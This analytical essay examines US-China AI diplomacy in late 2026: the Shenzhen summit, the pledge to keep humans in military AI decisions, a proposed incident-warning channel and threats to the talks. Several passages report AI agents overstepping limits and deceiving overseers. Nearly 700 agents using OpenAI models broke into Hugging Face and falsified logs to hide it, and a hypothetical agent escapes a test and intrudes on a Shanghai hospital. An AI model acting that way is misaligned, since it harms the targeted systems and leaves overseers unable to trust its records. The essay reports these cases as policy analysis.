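On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the responsible department" without naming it, according to the financial site Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). A month later, Bessent described the plans more fully to an American audience. Besides the warning channel and the exchange of testing practices, he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik.

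### Shenzhen: what each side reported

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on subjects including super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account mentions no new agreement on AI.

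American officials gave more details after they returned home. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this very important and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

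The Chinese account does not confirm the agreement on military decisions. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with the agreement, but he had said almost the same thing in Washington two months earlier, so it is weak evidence of a new promise. Bessent may well be right about what the two presidents told each other, but Beijing could more easily deny or reinterpret an oral understanding than the Lima promise, which it published itself.

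Bessent's wording also leaves unclear what was promised. He first spoke of "any" military decision, then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Many warships have guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. If AI ran such a gun, it might violate the first version of the promise but probably not the second. The first version could require real changes, since American policy lets the armed forces use autonomous weapons if people exercise "appropriate" judgment over them. The second would require little beyond what the two militaries say they already do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human involvement is enough.

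It is not clear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two governments had scheduled it for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants through their trade consultations. The Korea Times had interpreted the promised exchange as the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the two governments had already kept their promise when their presidents mentioned AI there, and the officials' round was an addition. The promise is very hard to break because it is loose enough to allow this reading.

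### How an incident channel would work

The governments have not said when the incident channel will open, which events it will cover, or what each must tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several experts how it might work, and their suggestions combine roughly as follows. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent escapes the test and breaks into a hospital's computers in Shanghai.

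1. The company discovers what happened and tells the American government.
2. An American office decides whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
3. Technical staff in that office send a notice to their Chinese counterparts.
4. The Chinese staff compare the notice with what the hospital is seeing, and reply.
5. If the incident threatens something critical, both offices alert their leaders.

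Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. This may be the hardest step. The United States has no such federal rule. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only to a state office and normally within 15 days. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so Beijing might learn of an incident from the hospital long before the company's report reached Washington.

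A company may also not know what its agents have done. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents using OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing could have spent a week believing that Americans were attacking it.

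The experts expect different thresholds for sending a notice. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose agents break into systems in the other country 100 times a year and cause serious harm twice. Triolo's trigger would produce about two notices a week, and Chan's would produce two a year. Frequent notices would give the two staffs practice in working together but would also reveal many more of each country's failures. Rare notices would be easier to accept, but the staffs might hardly know one another when a serious incident occurred.

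Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident by one of its companies or an attack by criminals operating from its territory, but it will not report an attack that it ordered. So the channel would also have to carry questions from a government that thinks it is under attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

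A bare denial would not help much, because an attacker would send one too. Suppose the Chinese government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington would send a denial after 90% of accidents and 80% of attacks. A denial would then raise the government's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 53%. But if the notice also listed the network addresses the agent was using, the Chinese could block them, so an attacker would rarely disclose them. If Washington would send this fuller notice after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, receiving it would raise the estimate to 90%.

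That kind of detail is also what governments most like to keep secret. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice about the Shanghai hospital could give the time, the systems affected, the addresses to block and whether the company had shut down the agent. It would not need to include the model's weights or explain how the agent got out. If the Chinese reply confirmed which systems the agent had reached, American intelligence would learn which ones were vulnerable. A standard form with a few fixed questions would limit what either side gave away. The two governments could also promise not to publicize the notices, as the American and Soviet navies did with complaints under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

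Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or something equally critical, should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff for less serious incidents, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government has said publicly who will do this work.

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. "AI incident" is much harder to define. If someone in Brazil downloaded an openly released Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank, Washington might say that China should have sent a warning. Beijing might reply that no Chinese company was involved and that it knew nothing about the attack.

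Even a well-designed channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff might be more willing to answer, since responding to a question about network addresses concedes nothing politically. But Chinese staff would need permission to respond without waiting for the party leadership, and American staff would need similar permission from the White House.

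### Which forum each government wants

China says that AI governance belongs mainly at the United Nations and that its talks with Washington are supplementary. Asked in November 2026 about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Beijing does not seem to see a contradiction between this objection and its own two-country dialogue with Washington. In that dialogue, it can complain directly about chip restrictions and be treated as one of two leading powers. At the UN, it can win support from the many countries that want more access to AI.

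The Trump administration rejects global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. At the autonomous weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026, the administration also opposed starting talks on a binding treaty. Trump has long argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China, and WGCU describes his "joint guardrails" as new for him.

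China will discuss AI in both bilateral and multilateral talks, while the United States currently accepts limits only in arrangements it can shape directly. A government that wants the United States to discuss restraint on AI therefore has to accept small meetings. This was less true under Biden. In 2024, the United States and China each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, though neither resolution was binding.

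Either Biden's administration or Trump's may also be unusual among recent ones, so it is hard to predict what the next president will want. If Washington returned to the UN after 2028, negotiators there could use definitions and procedures from the bilateral dialogue, which the two countries leading AI development would already have tried.

### The three tests

The table applies the three tests of a lasting effect in order, with rough judgments as of late November 2026.

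| Commitment | Would not have happened anyway | Survives new leaders and quarrels | Survives new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks, agreed in 2023 | Probably | No: one round, then a 28-month gap | Never tested |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Doubtful for the United States, unknown for China | Yes, so far | Probably |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Probably, if the channel opens | Chip disputes yes; a new leader not yet | Depends on the definition of an incident |
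| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Depends on which version | Too early | Probably, if the two sides define the terms |

The incident channel could pass the first test in a modest way. American companies already disclose some incidents publicly, sometimes in long reports, but often weeks later. No comparable line between the two governments exists for AI, so a private warning within hours would change what they do.

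On the third test, much depends on how the two sides define an incident. A definition based on harm, such as a hospital losing the use of its computers, will still make sense when today's models are obsolete. One based on models above a certain size would lose its meaning as smaller models became more capable, much as the SALT I limit on launchers did when each missile began to carry several warheads.

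None of these commitments limits how either country develops AI, so even if they all lasted for decades, they would not show that bilateral talks can slow frontier AI.

### What threatens the talks

The 2026 talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", the two countries would never have a problem, according to Ng. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The previous AI talks stopped after a change of president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor might drop these talks too, particularly if Trump's friendliness toward Xi has become unpopular.

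A less obvious weakness is that trade officials run the talks. Bessent and He Lifeng led the September round, and the two sides prepared the next one through their trade consultations. This gives AI regular meetings and the attention of senior officials. But their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the negotiators stop meeting, there might be no one to run the AI talks. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, kept holding their yearly reviews during unrelated disputes.

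Disputes over chips are the most immediate threat. New American limits on remote access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote them. Bessent is therefore responsible for both the AI talks with China and some of the restrictions China most dislikes. He might be able to trade concessions on one for progress on the other, but Chinese officials may suspect that the talks exist partly to make the restrictions easier to accept.

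So far the talks have continued despite this. The summit went ahead even though Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Bessent said the matter did not come up with the Chinese. Both governments also have some reason to care less about sales of American chips. Trump wants to sell China only older ones and says he would accept selling none. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own chips.

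The absence of verification matters more for some promises than others. Nobody has to inspect a warning channel, because each side will learn whether the other uses it. The promise about military decisions is harder to verify. An outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it, and neither government will let the other examine its command systems. China and the United States could exchange doctrine or training manuals, which would be better than nothing, but these would show only what their forces are supposed to do in a war.

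### What holds them together

Both governments want to avoid a war started by a software failure, whoever is the US president. Biden and Trump disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, but both agreed with Xi to hold official talks on AI and to keep humans in control of some of its uses. The idea of cooperating on AI has carried over more than any institution has, since the 2026 dialogue has a new name and new leaders, and United Daily News describes the September round as the first.

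A warning channel could be fairly stable under the formula for two rivals. The gain from breaking the deal first (T) is very large for a pause on frontier AI, but a government gains almost nothing by being the first to stop using a warning channel. When T is no larger than the deal's yearly benefit (B), keeping the deal is worthwhile whatever the risk that it will collapse for outside reasons. The main danger is therefore a quarrel that interrupts the channel, not cheating by one side. The interruption can be long, as the suspensions of the US–China maritime talks showed, but the two sides can resume the channel without renegotiating anything.

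A deal that limited the technology itself would be much harder to keep. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China, though behind the United States in AI, is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable approving talks, and that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. If both are right, a smaller American lead could make the talks harder, because Washington would be less confident and Beijing would see less reason to accept limits.

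The incident channel has a reasonable chance of lasting if it opens and its staff begin using it before the next presidential election. The dialogue is less likely to last because either side can cancel a meeting to protest about something else. The promise about military decisions is the hardest to judge because the Chinese account of the summit does not include it and Bessent's two versions would require different things.

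### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce will probably take up most of their time. The experts VOA interviewed had low expectations for progress in November. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

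The same modest standard would suit Miami, but two results would be more useful than another statement that AI should remain under human control. First, the governments could name the offices at each end of the incident channel and give at least one example of an event that would require a notice. Second, they could publish the same sentence on military decisions, as they did on nuclear weapons after Lima. Matching statements would show that Beijing accepts the agreement Bessent described, though they would not prove that either military had changed.
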